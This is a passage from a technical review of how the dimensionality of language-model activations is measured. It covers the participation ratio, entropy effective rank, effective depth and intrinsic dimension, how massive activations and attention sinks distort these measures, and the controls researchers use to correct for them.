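Gahtan and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that a 32-layer model with an effective depth of 1.15 wastes about 30 of its layers. Unrelated updates or random weights would also give a low effective depth. Correlated updates can still be useful, and CKA would not detect anything a layer achieved by rotating its input.

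An experiment with a small 12-layer character-level model trained on Shakespeare suggests that some similarity between layers may be necessary. The researchers multiplied the old state by a constant before each addition, to carry less of it over. Effective depth hardly changed with a constant of 0.75 and nearly tripled with 0.25, but at 0.25 the model learned to predict characters no better than their overall frequencies would allow. The trade-off may look different at larger scales.

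Effective depth may not track a model's ability either. In the Qwen3.5 family, effective depth as a fraction of the number of layers, L, had a correlation of −0.90 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Effective depth itself was higher in the largest model than in the smallest, but the fraction fell because L grew faster. The larger models also had more parameters.

The measure is too broad to guide pruning because it describes the similarity of all the states in a model, while pruning depends on how the output changes when a particular layer is removed. A ratio of 0.03 to 0.05, typical of the larger models, would suggest that almost every layer is expendable, but pruning studies remove only 25% to 50% of layers. Gahtan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing layers by local scores such as Block Influence, or by testing the effect of removing them.

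## Counting directions: the participation ratio

Effective depth summarises a whole network. The participation ratio (PR) describes a single layer, as a soft count of the directions over which its activations spread. If λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of the layer's covariance matrix C, then

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = tr(C)² / tr(C²).

The two forms agree because the trace of a matrix, tr, equals the sum of its eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of C² are the squares of those of C. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives pᵢ, the share of the variance along direction i. In terms of these shares,

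PR = 1 / Σpᵢ².

The elliptical cloud from the first section has shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.82, so its PR is 1.22.

### Bounds, scale and equal directions

The PR lies between 1 and the rank of C, the number of non-zero eigenvalues. Expanding the numerator, (Σλᵢ)², gives the denominator, Σλᵢ², plus cross products. These cross products are never negative because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the PR is at least 1. It equals 1 only when all the variance lies along one direction.

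The upper bound holds because the mean of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of their mean. For the r non-zero eigenvalues this gives Σλᵢ²/r ≥ (Σλᵢ/r)², which rearranges to PR ≤ r. The PR reaches r only when all r eigenvalues are equal. After centring, n rows span at most n − 1 directions, so 200 prompts can't give a PR above 199, however wide the model is.

Rotation preserves the eigenvalues and a common scale factor cancels out of the ratio, so neither changes the PR. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, and so does scaling each token to unit length.

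If n directions each hold 1/n of the variance, the PR is n. If the shares pᵢ are unequal, the PR is the number of equal directions that would have the same concentration, Σpᵢ². This concentration is the probability that two independent random picks land on the same direction, when each direction's chance of being picked equals its share of the variance. For n equal directions, that probability is 1/n.

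The participation ratio (PR) is a soft count because tiny eigenvalues barely affect it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) contrast it with the rank in this respect in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. Ten eigenvalues of 1 give a rank and a PR of 10. Adding an eleventh eigenvalue of 0.01 raises the rank to 11 but the PR only to 10.02.

### From trapped waves to neural recordings

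The measure comes from physics. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) lists several uses there, including Anderson localisation, in which disorder in a material traps a wave in a small region. If pᵢ is the share of the wave's intensity at site i, then 1/Σpᵢ² is roughly the number of sites that participate in the wave.

Neuroscientists apply the formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of many neurons recorded together. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) applied it to firing rates in alert rats, comparing ongoing activity with responses to stimuli. *Metastable attractors explain the variable timing of stable behavioral action sequences* (2020) computed it separately for each recurring pattern of activity, to count the directions in which the neurons' activity fluctuated around that pattern.

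Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, write the PR in terms of the entries of C:

PR = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)).

Here N is the number of neurons, v is the standard deviation of their variances, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the covariances between pairs. The values v, m and s are each divided by the average variance. In recordings from the mouse visual cortex, s was much larger than m, so the PR was low mainly because of many weak and varied correlations, and much less because the neurons' activity rose and fell together.

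The formula holds for any covariance matrix, including that of a residual stream. For example, a stream of width 4,096 has a PR of only 364 if its coordinates all have the same variance and their covariances average zero with a standard deviation of 5% of that variance. Few pairs of coordinates would look related, but there are more than eight million pairs, so their small covariances together greatly reduce the PR.

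A popular rule of thumb is that if the PR is k, the k largest components typically hold 70–80% of the variance. Chun and colleagues credit it to Gao, Trautmann and colleagues' *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (2017). The rule depends on the shape of the spectrum, so it is better to compute the explained variance than to infer it from the PR. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that for a smoothly decaying spectrum, the PR reflects the scale of the decay. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, by a factor of e every s components, the PR is about 2s and the first 2s components hold 86% of the variance. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, a spectrum of 4,096 eigenvalues has a PR of 48, but the first 48 components hold only 50% of the variance.

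### One strong direction and a hundred weak ones

Suppose one direction holds half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, with 0.5% each. Then

Σpᵢ² = 0.5² + 100 × 0.005² = 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.2525,

so the PR is 3.96. The four largest components hold just 51.5% of the variance, well below what the rule of thumb suggests.

The entropy effective rank is another soft count, the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares:

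exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ) = exp(0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 200) = √(2 × 200) = 20.

So the same spectrum has about 4 directions by one count and 20 by the other. The size of the gap depends on the share of the strongest direction:

| Share of the strongest direction | PR | Entropy effective rank | Components for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 87 | 90 |
| 50% | 3.96 | 20 | 81 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1 |

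The PR and the entropy effective rank are both averages of 1/p, weighted by variance, where p is a direction's share of the variance. This is the number of directions there would be if all had that share. In the example, half of the variance comes from a direction with 1/p = 2, and the other half from directions with 1/p = 200. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 200 is 101, which is the rank. The geometric mean, √(2 × 200), is 20, the entropy effective rank. The harmonic mean, 2/(1/2 + 1/200), is 3.96, the PR. The harmonic mean is the most sensitive of the three to small values, so the PR is the count most affected by the strongest direction, which has the smallest 1/p.

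These counts belong to a family that Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, connect to Hill's 1973 work in ecology, where the shares are those of species. The count of order q is

(Σpᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

Order 0 gives the rank and order 2 gives the PR. At order 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which is the entropy effective rank. Raising the order gives more weight to directions with large eigenvalues, so the count never increases. The PR is therefore never larger than the entropy effective rank, and the two are equal only when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

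The PR is better for measuring how much a few directions dominate a layer, or when the weak directions are mostly noise. It also takes less compute. The entropy effective rank is better when weak directions might matter, as they did for a token's language in the multilingual comparison.

The PR is nearly useless for studying the weak directions once one direction is very strong, because it can't exceed 1/p², where p is the largest share. If that share is one half, the PR can't exceed 4. Spreading the other half evenly over 2,500 directions instead of 100 raises the entropy effective rank from 20 to 100, but the PR only from 3.96 to 4.00. A single token with a huge activation can cause this in a layer. Reporting the PR, the entropy effective rank and the largest share together makes such cases easy to recognise.

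Summary numbers don't determine the spectrum. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) compare two sets of eigenvalues, (7, 7, 1) and (9, 3, 3). Both have a PR of 225/99, or 2.27, but the first cloud is a flattened disc and the second is elongated. Their entropy effective ranks differ only slightly, at 2.44 and 2.59. A plot of the eigenvalues shows the difference immediately.

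### Explained variance, matrix entropy and coordinates

Papers also use "dimension" for several other quantities, some of which can differ from the PR by a factor of ten or more.

Many researchers report the number of leading components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, usually 90% or 95%. This number includes many weak directions that hardly affect the PR. In the metaphor embeddings of Schaeffer and colleagues, 90% of the variance took 60 to 110 components, while the pooled PR with the plain instruction was 13.8. The threshold is also arbitrary, which is why *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* suggests the PR as an alternative. In the last row of the table above, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% increases the number of components from 1 to 51.

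Matrix-based entropy is much closer to the counts above. Researchers compute the dot products between all pairs of samples, XXᵀ, divide this matrix by its trace so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and take the entropy of those eigenvalues. XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the exponential of the Shannon version is the entropy effective rank of X. The exponential of the Rényi entropy of order 2, −ln Σpᵢ², is the PR. But studies of matrix-based entropy often don't centre the data, which changes the count.

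Wu and colleagues also divide the entropy by the logarithm of the rank r, which puts it between 0 and 1. A normalised value e corresponds to a count of r to the power e. At a rank of 1,600, a value of 0.5 means 40 directions and 0.1 means about 2. In their model with 2 billion parameters and a constant width of 1,600, the normalised entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers, so by this count little more than one direction remained. A design with narrower middle layers kept the normalised entropy higher.

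A participation ratio over coordinates uses the entries of a vector instead of eigenvalues. For a single vector h it is

(Σhᵢ²)² / Σhᵢ⁴,

and it counts the coordinates that carry the vector's squared length, much like the sites of a trapped wave. This depends on the axes. The vector (1, 0) scores 1, but turning it by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), which scores 2. The highest possible score is d, and even a random direction in a wide stream scores only about d/3.

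One can also put the variances of the coordinates into the formula in place of the eigenvalues. In the elliptical cloud both variances are 1, which gives 2 instead of 1.22. The coordinate version is never smaller than the PR of the eigenvalues, because it leaves the squared covariances out of the denominator. It can show whether a few coordinates dominate, but it doesn't measure how many directions the cloud occupies.

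### Intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimate

Points can lie on a curved surface that has far fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move along this surface from a typical point. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one can move only forwards or backwards along it. But points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance in two directions, so their PR is 2.

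The difference can be much larger. Take the closed curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t).

A single number, t, fixes the position on the curve. For evenly spaced values of t, the 100 coordinates have equal variances and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 100.

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates the intrinsic dimension from the two nearest neighbours of each point. A common version takes the following steps:

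1. For each activation, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
3. Average ln μ over all activations.
4. Divide 1 by this average.

The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant within each small neighbourhood. The nearest neighbour, the only other point inside the ball of radius r₂, is then equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. In D dimensions, a ball with 1/x of the radius has x^(−D) of the volume. The probability that μ is greater than x is therefore x^(−D), so the average of ln μ is 1/D.

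The median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only 1.07 in ten, so small errors in the distances matter more in ten dimensions. Chun and colleagues say that TwoNN, unlike the PR, doesn't depend on the number of samples, but is often highly sensitive to noise. This makes sense because noise has its largest relative effect on the smallest distances and usually points in every direction.

The PR can be smaller or larger than the TwoNN estimate. A cloud with variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 has a PR of 1.04, but with enough points TwoNN would give an estimate of three. Johnston and Fusi (2023) give an example of the opposite case in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. They trained a network to spread five independent variables over as many directions as possible while still being able to reconstruct them. The PR rose from 5 to about 190,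 although the same five variables determined every activation.

### States, updates and Jacobians

Researchers compute the PR of several objects in the same network, and each measures something different. The PR of a layer's states counts the directions over which the residual stream varies, and that stream includes everything earlier layers added. The PR of the layer's updates, f(l), counts the directions over which its own contribution varies.

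The PR of the updates can differ greatly from the PR of the states. Suppose the states vary along one direction with variance 100, and a layer adds an unrelated update with variance 1 in each of 50 other directions. The PR of the updates is 50, but the PR of the states rises only from 1 to 2.2, because the original direction still accounts for two thirds of the variance. A flat curve of state PRs across layers is therefore weak evidence that the layers add little that is new.

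For a layer's Jacobian, J, the PR uses the singular values σᵢ, which are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks small changes to its input in different directions. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* uses

PR(J) = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

PR(J) is the participation ratio of the cloud of output changes that a layer produces from a small, perfectly round cloud of input changes. This is because the covariance of those output changes is proportional to JJᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the σᵢ². A layer that passes its input along unchanged has a PR(J) equal to the full width, even if the model's real activations vary in only two directions. In the study's three models, PR(J) for single layers ranged from 9 to 1,860.

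The study also multiplies the Jacobians of successive layers to see how a small change in the first layer affects the final output. For all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the product had an entropy effective rank of 6.7, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. (An appendix calls the collapse to about 7 a "participation ratio", but the formula it gives is for entropy effective rank.) The Llama spectra include only the 512 largest singular values, so the last layer's value is probably too low. This cutoff doesn't explain the collapse, since 6.7 is far below 512. In OLMo 3 7B, the product's effective rank across the whole network was about 326 before training and 42 after it, so training caused most of the narrowing in that model.

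A low PR shows that the network amplifies a few directions far more than the rest, but it doesn't show that the others are lost. For example, a map that stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves 999 others unchanged has a PR of 1.2, even though it preserves all 1,000 directions. The paper's conclusion that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end" is therefore stronger than the measurement allows. The Jacobians also treat each token as if it were alone in its text, so they leave out everything that reaches a token from other positions.

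Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, use the PR for weight matrices as well as activations. Their general definition for weights squares the singular values, as in the formula for J, but in the theoretical part of the paper they use (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ² because it gives a simpler expression. The two versions can give very different values. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred activation matrix, so the unsquared formula takes the square root of every eigenvalue and makes the spectrum much flatter. For the example with one strong direction and 100 weak ones, it gives 60.5 instead of 3.96.

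### Computing the participation ratio from traces

The trace form requires no eigenvalues. Since C is symmetric, tr(C²) is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The following procedure reads the activations in batches and never stores more than one batch and one d × d matrix:

```
n = 0;  s = zeros(d);  S = zeros(d, d)     # double precision
for each batch H (one row per sample):
    n = n + number of rows in H
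    s = s + sum of the rows of H
    S = S + Hᵀ H
m  = s / n
C  = S / n − m mᵀ
PR = (sum of the diagonal of C)² / (sum of the squares of all entries of C)
```

For the elliptical cloud, the diagonal entries of C sum to 2, and the squares of all four entries of C sum to 1 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 3.28. The participation ratio is therefore 2²/3.28 ≈ 1.22, as before.

Subtracting mmᵀ can lose precision when the mean vector is much longer than the typical deviation from it, as it often is in a residual stream. Double precision is usually enough. If it isn't, one pass can compute the mean and a second can subtract it from each row before multiplying. To measure updates, the same code can be run on the state after the layer minus the state before it.

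If all the rows fit in memory and there are fewer rows than dimensions, it is faster to centre the matrix and compute the same ratio from XcXcᵀ, which is only n × n. Unlike the participation ratio, the entropy effective rank requires the individual eigenvalues. These take longer to compute for a wide model, but they can come from the same matrix.

The centring step should subtract each column's mean over samples. Chun and colleagues point out that subtracting each row's mean over coordinates generally gives a different dimension. With few samples, the code's result tends to be too low, partly because n centred rows span at most n − 1 directions.

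### What the participation ratio leaves out

The PR doesn't identify the directions it counts. Two layers can both have a PR of 20 and have no directions in common.

The PR doesn't measure how widely the activations spread along those directions either. Schaeffer and colleagues ranked twelve topics by the diversity of the metaphors models wrote about them. Metaphors about time were among the most similar to one another, but time had one of the two highest scores on both the PR and the effective rank. Most of these metaphors compared time to a river, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

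The PR also does not measure what the directions encode. In Johnston and Fusi's experiment, the representation with a PR of about 190 carried the same five variables as the original with a PR of 5, but it was harder to generalise from. A linear classifier trained on one half of the range of inputs did poorly on the other half. When they trained a second network on this representation to perform several classification tasks, the original variables became easy to read again. With only one task, the activations collapsed onto a single direction and most of the structure disappeared.

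Ratzon and Barak trained networks to predict observations further ahead. In one image-generating network, this lowered the PR, made the underlying state easier to decode linearly and improved accuracy on combinations not seen in training. A low PR can therefore accompany either a well-organised representation or one that has lost information, and telling them apart requires testing for the information itself.

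Finally, the PR describes the activations, not how later layers use them. A direction with high variance may have no effect on the output, while one with almost no variance may have a large effect. The number of directions that affect the output is a causal quantity, so measuring it requires changing the activations.

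## When a few tokens or directions dominate the result

When one direction accounts for a large share p of the variance, the participation ratio can be at most 1/p². In most language models, a single token near the start of the text produces such a direction throughout the middle layers.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They define an entry of the residual stream as massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the layer's median. McClendon and colleagues point out that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so they look for the largest entry relative to the median instead of applying a fixed threshold.

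There are usually fewer than ten massive activations in a layer. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text. A researcher can leave them out of a measurement, but the model's performance depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, performance dropped sharply, but replacing them with their averages over many texts made almost no difference, so they work like a constant that the model adds to its computation. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Pythia 160M. Zeroing the six largest activations cut accuracy from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random ones left it at almost 41%.

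Massive activations tend to appear abruptly. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in LLaMA-2-7B they arise in the feed-forward sublayer of the second layer and last until the final feed-forward sublayer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and argues that one layer is responsible in every model family examined. The single-layer account may be too simple, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations build up in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B.

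Attention sinks usually accompany massive activations. A sink is a token that receives a large share of a head's attention although it carries little content. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink at the first token if that token receives at least 0.3 of the head's attention on average. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the largest jump in the first token's activations came two layers before the largest jump in attention to it in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama.

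### How they form

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains the jump for models that use SwiGLU, a common feed-forward design that multiplies two projections of its input. If both projections grow with the input's component along some direction, doubling that component roughly quadruples the output. In a few early layers, the strongest amplification of this kind occurs along a single shared input direction, and any token that aligns with it develops massive activations. Shi and colleagues add that the preceding normalisation contributes. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the largest normalisation gains fall on coordinates where the first token already has large values, so the feed-forward sublayer receives a longer vector for that token than for the others.

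The next normalisation step turns all massive tokens into nearly the same vector. Their keys, which attention heads match against the queries of later tokens, are therefore nearly constant too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* argues that a sink forms in any head whose queries line up better with this nearly constant key than with the keys of ordinary tokens.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that training produces such large values because they limit the gradient reaching the first token. Gradients flow back to the first token from every later token that attends to it, and they accumulate there. Large values make the first token's vector longer, which shrinks the gradient that passes back through normalisation. McClendon and colleagues describe a test in which weakening the gradients along one attention pathway suppressed massive activations but left the sinks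 in place. If that result holds, a sink can exist without a massive activation.

The size of massive activations also depends on the architecture and training settings. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gated attention, which scales attention outputs by a learned gate, reduced both sinks and massive activations in Pythia-410M. GPT OSS gives each head a learned way to attend to nothing, yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations at its first token. McClendon and colleagues varied weight decay and found that the peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak.

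They also compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in random seed. None of one run's three largest sink coordinates were among the three largest in the other runs. A list of coordinates to exclude therefore applies to a single trained model, not to every model with the same architecture.

### Why one long vector forces a dominant direction

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved how a long first token affects the spectrum. Take the uncentred activation matrix X of one prompt, with one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first token, R the sum of the squared lengths of all other tokens, and α the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. The largest singular value σ₁ of X then satisfies

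σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof is short. For any unit vector v, one can add up the squared components of all rows along v, and σ₁² is the largest total that any v can give. Choosing v along the first token gives M from that token and αR from the rest, so σ₁² must be at least this large. The squared singular values add up to M + R, and the share of the largest direction is therefore

p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R) ≥ M / (M + R).

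Suppose the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of 100 others. If the others have length 1, M is 10,000 and R is 100. The top share is then at least 10,000/10,100, or 0.990, so the uncentred PR is at most 1/0.990², or 1.02. The paper's bound on the entropy limits the entropy effective rank to 1.11. These limits hold even if the other 100 vectors are all at right angles to one another, in which case their uncentred PR without the first token would be 100.

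| Length of the first token | Number of other tokens, each of length 1 | Top share, at least | Uncentred PR, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.990 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.909 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.002 |

Longer prompts dilute the effect, so the PR of a layer can rise with prompt length although nothing about the individual tokens has changed.

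Only the ratio of M to R matters, and a change in either one can alter it. In Gemma 7B, all token vectors start out long. The first token's vector stays long while the others shrink, which produces the same low entropy as a growing first-token vector does in other models. Near the end of most networks, the other vectors lengthen until the first is less than ten times as long. A late rise in a within-prompt PR may therefore show only that the vectors have become more equal in length.

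Massive activations can also occur at several tokens, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that n such tokens would leave at most about n dominant directions. There may be fewer if the tokens share massive coordinates.

### Why centring helps in some designs and not in others

Subtracting the prompt's mean barely changes the result. Suppose there are T tokens and all except the first, x₀, average to zero. The mean is then x₀/T. Centring turns the first row into (1 − 1/T)x₀ and adds −x₀/T to each of the others. Together, these pieces have a squared length of

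(1 − 1/T)²M + (T − 1)M/T² = (1 − 1/T)M.

In the 101-token example, 99% of M remains after centring, and the top share is still at least 0.990. Centring removes what all rows have in common, but a first token with a large norm is a single row that differs from all the others.

The effect is quite different when the matrix has one row per prompt:

- If each row is the vector at position 0, the outlier almost disappears. In a model with a BOS token, this vector is identical for every text, so centring leaves nothing. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, but Shi and colleagues found that its first-token vector kept nearly the same direction and length across different inputs once the massive activation had formed. The variance between prompts is therefore very small.
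- If each row is a last-token vector, the outlier isn't in the matrix unless the last token is itself massive.
- If each row is an average over tokens, the first token adds x₀/T to it. Centring removes this when all prompts have the same length. When lengths vary, it creates a spurious difference between prompts. A first token 100 times as long as the others adds 2 typical lengths to the average of a 50-token prompt, but only 0.5 to that of a 200-token prompt.

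Pooling all tokens of all prompts doesn't dilute the outlier, because each prompt contributes another copy of nearly the same vector.

### How much of the entropy trough is one token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues correlated layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm with changes in matrix-based entropy in six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters. The average correlation was −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. The norm's correlation with the share of heads that had a sink in the following layer was weaker, at 0.58. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the theorem's upper bound on entropy was nearly equal to the measured value, so there is little left for other causes to explain.

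They also prevented the massive activation from forming in LLaMA3 8B by removing the output of the first layer's feed-forward sublayer at the BOS token only. That token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and the sinks disappeared. Entropy remained at about 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Qwen2 7B required the same removal at two layers and Pythia 410M at four. In some models, the sinks remained even though the entropy had recovered.

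The paper's text gives these entropy values in bits, but a caption describes the plotted entropy as normalised, which would mean a fraction of the maximum. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to only 1.4 directions, so the matrix would still be highly compressed. If 0.5 is instead a fraction of the maximum, it corresponds to about 14 directions for a 200-token prompt. Some concentration remains under both readings, and the shared mean could account for part of it because the study doesn't centre its matrices.

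By removing the sinks, the ablation also changes how heads distribute their attention, so later tokens receive different updates. Part of the rise in entropy could come from those changes and not from the missing long row. A simpler check would be to run the model unchanged and delete the first row from the matrix before computing the entropy.

Even so, the theorem, the close match with the bound and the ablation together show that the trough in within-prompt entropy is largely due to one token. They don't show that the other tokens move into fewer directions, and the debate over mid-depth compression depends partly on whether they do. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar trough with pooled tokens. In the middle layers of all eight of their models, both the PR and the effective rank were at their lower bound, which means that essentially one direction dominated. They suggest that these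 layers distil the input into compact signals, but a first token with a large norm would give the same result.

### Outlier coordinates

Unlike a massive activation, which affects a few tokens, an outlier coordinate has unusually high variance across many tokens, so removing the first token doesn't get rid of it. If a coordinate holds a share v of the total variance, some principal direction must hold at least as much, so the PR can't exceed 1/v².

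Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether such coordinates distorted their results. They took 2,048 token vectors from 100 prompts and capped the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations from the mean. Before capping, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five together held about 19%. The PR curves with and without capping were indistinguishable, and the order of the eight models stayed the same for both PR and effective rank.

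This isn't surprising, since the PR can still be as high as 123 when one coordinate has 9% of the variance. The result also provides little evidence about the middle layers, because the study uses the last layer unless it specifies another, and massive activations have usually faded by that layer.

Capping at three standard deviations would not have solved the problem in the middle layers anyway, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. Suppose all of the first token's length in the earlier example lies in one coordinate. That coordinate's standard deviation is then about 10, so the cap reduces the token's length only from 100 to about 30. The top share falls from 0.99 to 0.90, and one direction still dominates. A cap based on the median and interquartile range would avoid this.

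### Four controls and the signal each can remove

It makes sense to try controls that target a known cause before those that act on whatever is large.

To drop position 0, the researcher runs the full text through the model and then leaves the first token out of the matrix. Deleting the token from the input would change the computation, and another token would probably take over its role. Leaving it out of the matrix loses no information about the text if the model uses a BOS token, but otherwise it loses the first word, which may matter in early layers. Massive activations also occur at full stops and line breaks, so it is safer to compare every token's norm with the median. Dropping these tokens loses more information, because a full stop can attend to the whole sentence before it.

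**Scaling tokens to unit length** makes the first token in the example one of 101 rows of equal length. It also handles tokens with very large vectors at unexpected positions. But it removes all real differences in length, which affect how far later layers can turn a vector, and it gives short vectors more weight than they had. It doesn't help if the same direction dominates every token.

**Removing leading components.** The researcher finds the one or few directions with the most variance and subtracts each vector's component along them. This doesn't require knowing why those directions dominate, so it can also remove the effect under study. In the earlier example with two prompts, the pooled covariance matrix had eigenvalues of 4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the first component was exactly the difference between the prompts. Removing it raises the PR from 1.5 to 2 but erases that difference. The leading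 directions may also change from layer to layer, so the method can remove different content at each one.

**Capping outlier coordinates** limits extreme values without discarding any token or direction completely. However, a coordinate may have high variance because it encodes something important about the input, and capping reduces its most extreme values. The result also depends on the choice of axes, unlike the PR itself.

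### The controls applied to effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues applied several of these controls to effective depth, their soft count of distinguishable states. The following values show the percentage by which effective depth is below their reference for unrelated updates. Negative values mean that it is above the reference.

| Model | Greatest relative length of first token | Default | Position 1 only | Unit length | Without top component | Without top three |
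|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 11.0 | −17.0 | +41.6 | +34.4 | +31.4 | +26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 309.7 | +23.9 | +41.0 | +41.3 | +38.6 | +35.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | +41.2 | +34.5 | +41.1 | +36.4 | +33.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | +40.9 | +16.4 | +44.3 | +39.2 | +35.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 10.0 | +28.3 | −6.5 | +30.1 | +20.0 | +11.4 |

Gemma-3-12b was the only one of the sixteen models in the main comparison to lie above the reference by default. Its value was −17.6% there and −17.0% in this table, and every control moved it to between +27% and +42%. Scaling the tokens to unit length was enough to do this, so the default result came from differences in token length. Llama's first token was far longer relative to its other tokens, but Llama's value changed much less than Gemma's. The length ratio is therefore useful as a warning of distortion but a poor guide to its size.

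OLMo-2-7B has no long first token, and scaling to unit length left its value almost unchanged, as expected. Removing three components lowered the value by nearly 8 percentage points, so this control can change the result even without an obvious outlier.

The position control is harder to interpret. Gahtan and colleagues replaced the average over all tokens with the vector at position 1 alone, which can draw on only the first two tokens of the passage. In Qwen3.5-9B this lowered the value by more than 24 points, whereas scaling to unit length raised it by about 3. The drop probably comes from using a single early token rather than from excluding position 0. Averaging over all positions from 1 onwards would better isolate the effect of excluding position 0.

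Removing one component isn't always enough, either. Gemma-3-27B, which Gahtan and colleagues tested in addition to the sixteen, was also 8.3% above the reference by default. It fell to 3.0% below when they removed one component and to 28.0% below when they removed three. Results for several numbers of removed components show whether a conclusion depends on that number.

The anomaly also seems to arise during training. With random weights, Gemma-3-4B's first token had a vector of ordinary length, and the model's effective depth was about 44% below the reference. Gahtan and colleagues keep the default measurement as their main result and report the controls next to it, which is sensible because each control also affects things other than the outlier.

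## Why some studies find a peak in the middle layers and others a trough

Published curves of dimension against depth seem to contradict each other. In some studies the middle layers have the most varied activations in the network, and in others the least varied. Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B appear in both groups of studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. In these two models, intrinsic dimension peaks in many of the layers where the entropy within a prompt is very low.

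### Intrinsic dimension peaks in the early or middle layers

Ansuini and colleagues (2019) found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls with depth in image classifiers. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, looked for the same pattern in transformers trained on proteins and images. They normalised the token vectors of each protein or image, averaged them, and applied the TwoNN estimator. In three protein models of increasing size, the dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 within the first third of the network. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half the layers, and rose again at the end. The image models peaked at 25 to 32 but dipped only to about 22, at 40% of their depth.

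Valeriani and colleagues measured how distinct the classes of proteins and images were by counting how many of a point's nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. The classes were most distinct in the low stretch after the peak. They describe three phases, in which the network expands the data into many dimensions, compresses it into a few meaningful ones, and then decodes it to reconstruct the input.

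Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096: OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and Mistral 7B. The texts were 20-token extracts from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection. Each sample had 10,000 rows, one for the last token of each extract. Their estimator, GRIDE, compares the distance to a point's 2k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its k-th. This is the same as TwoNN when k = 1, and a larger k extends it to larger neighbourhoods. Noise distorts the estimate at very short distances and curvature distorts it at long ones, so they chose an intermediate k, usually about 32, where the estimate was stable.

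In four of the models, the dimension began to climb at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. OPT's peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the final layer, smaller than the first in every model except OLMo. The dimensions were on the order of ten, far below the width of 4,096.

Several results suggest that the peak reflects something the models have learned:

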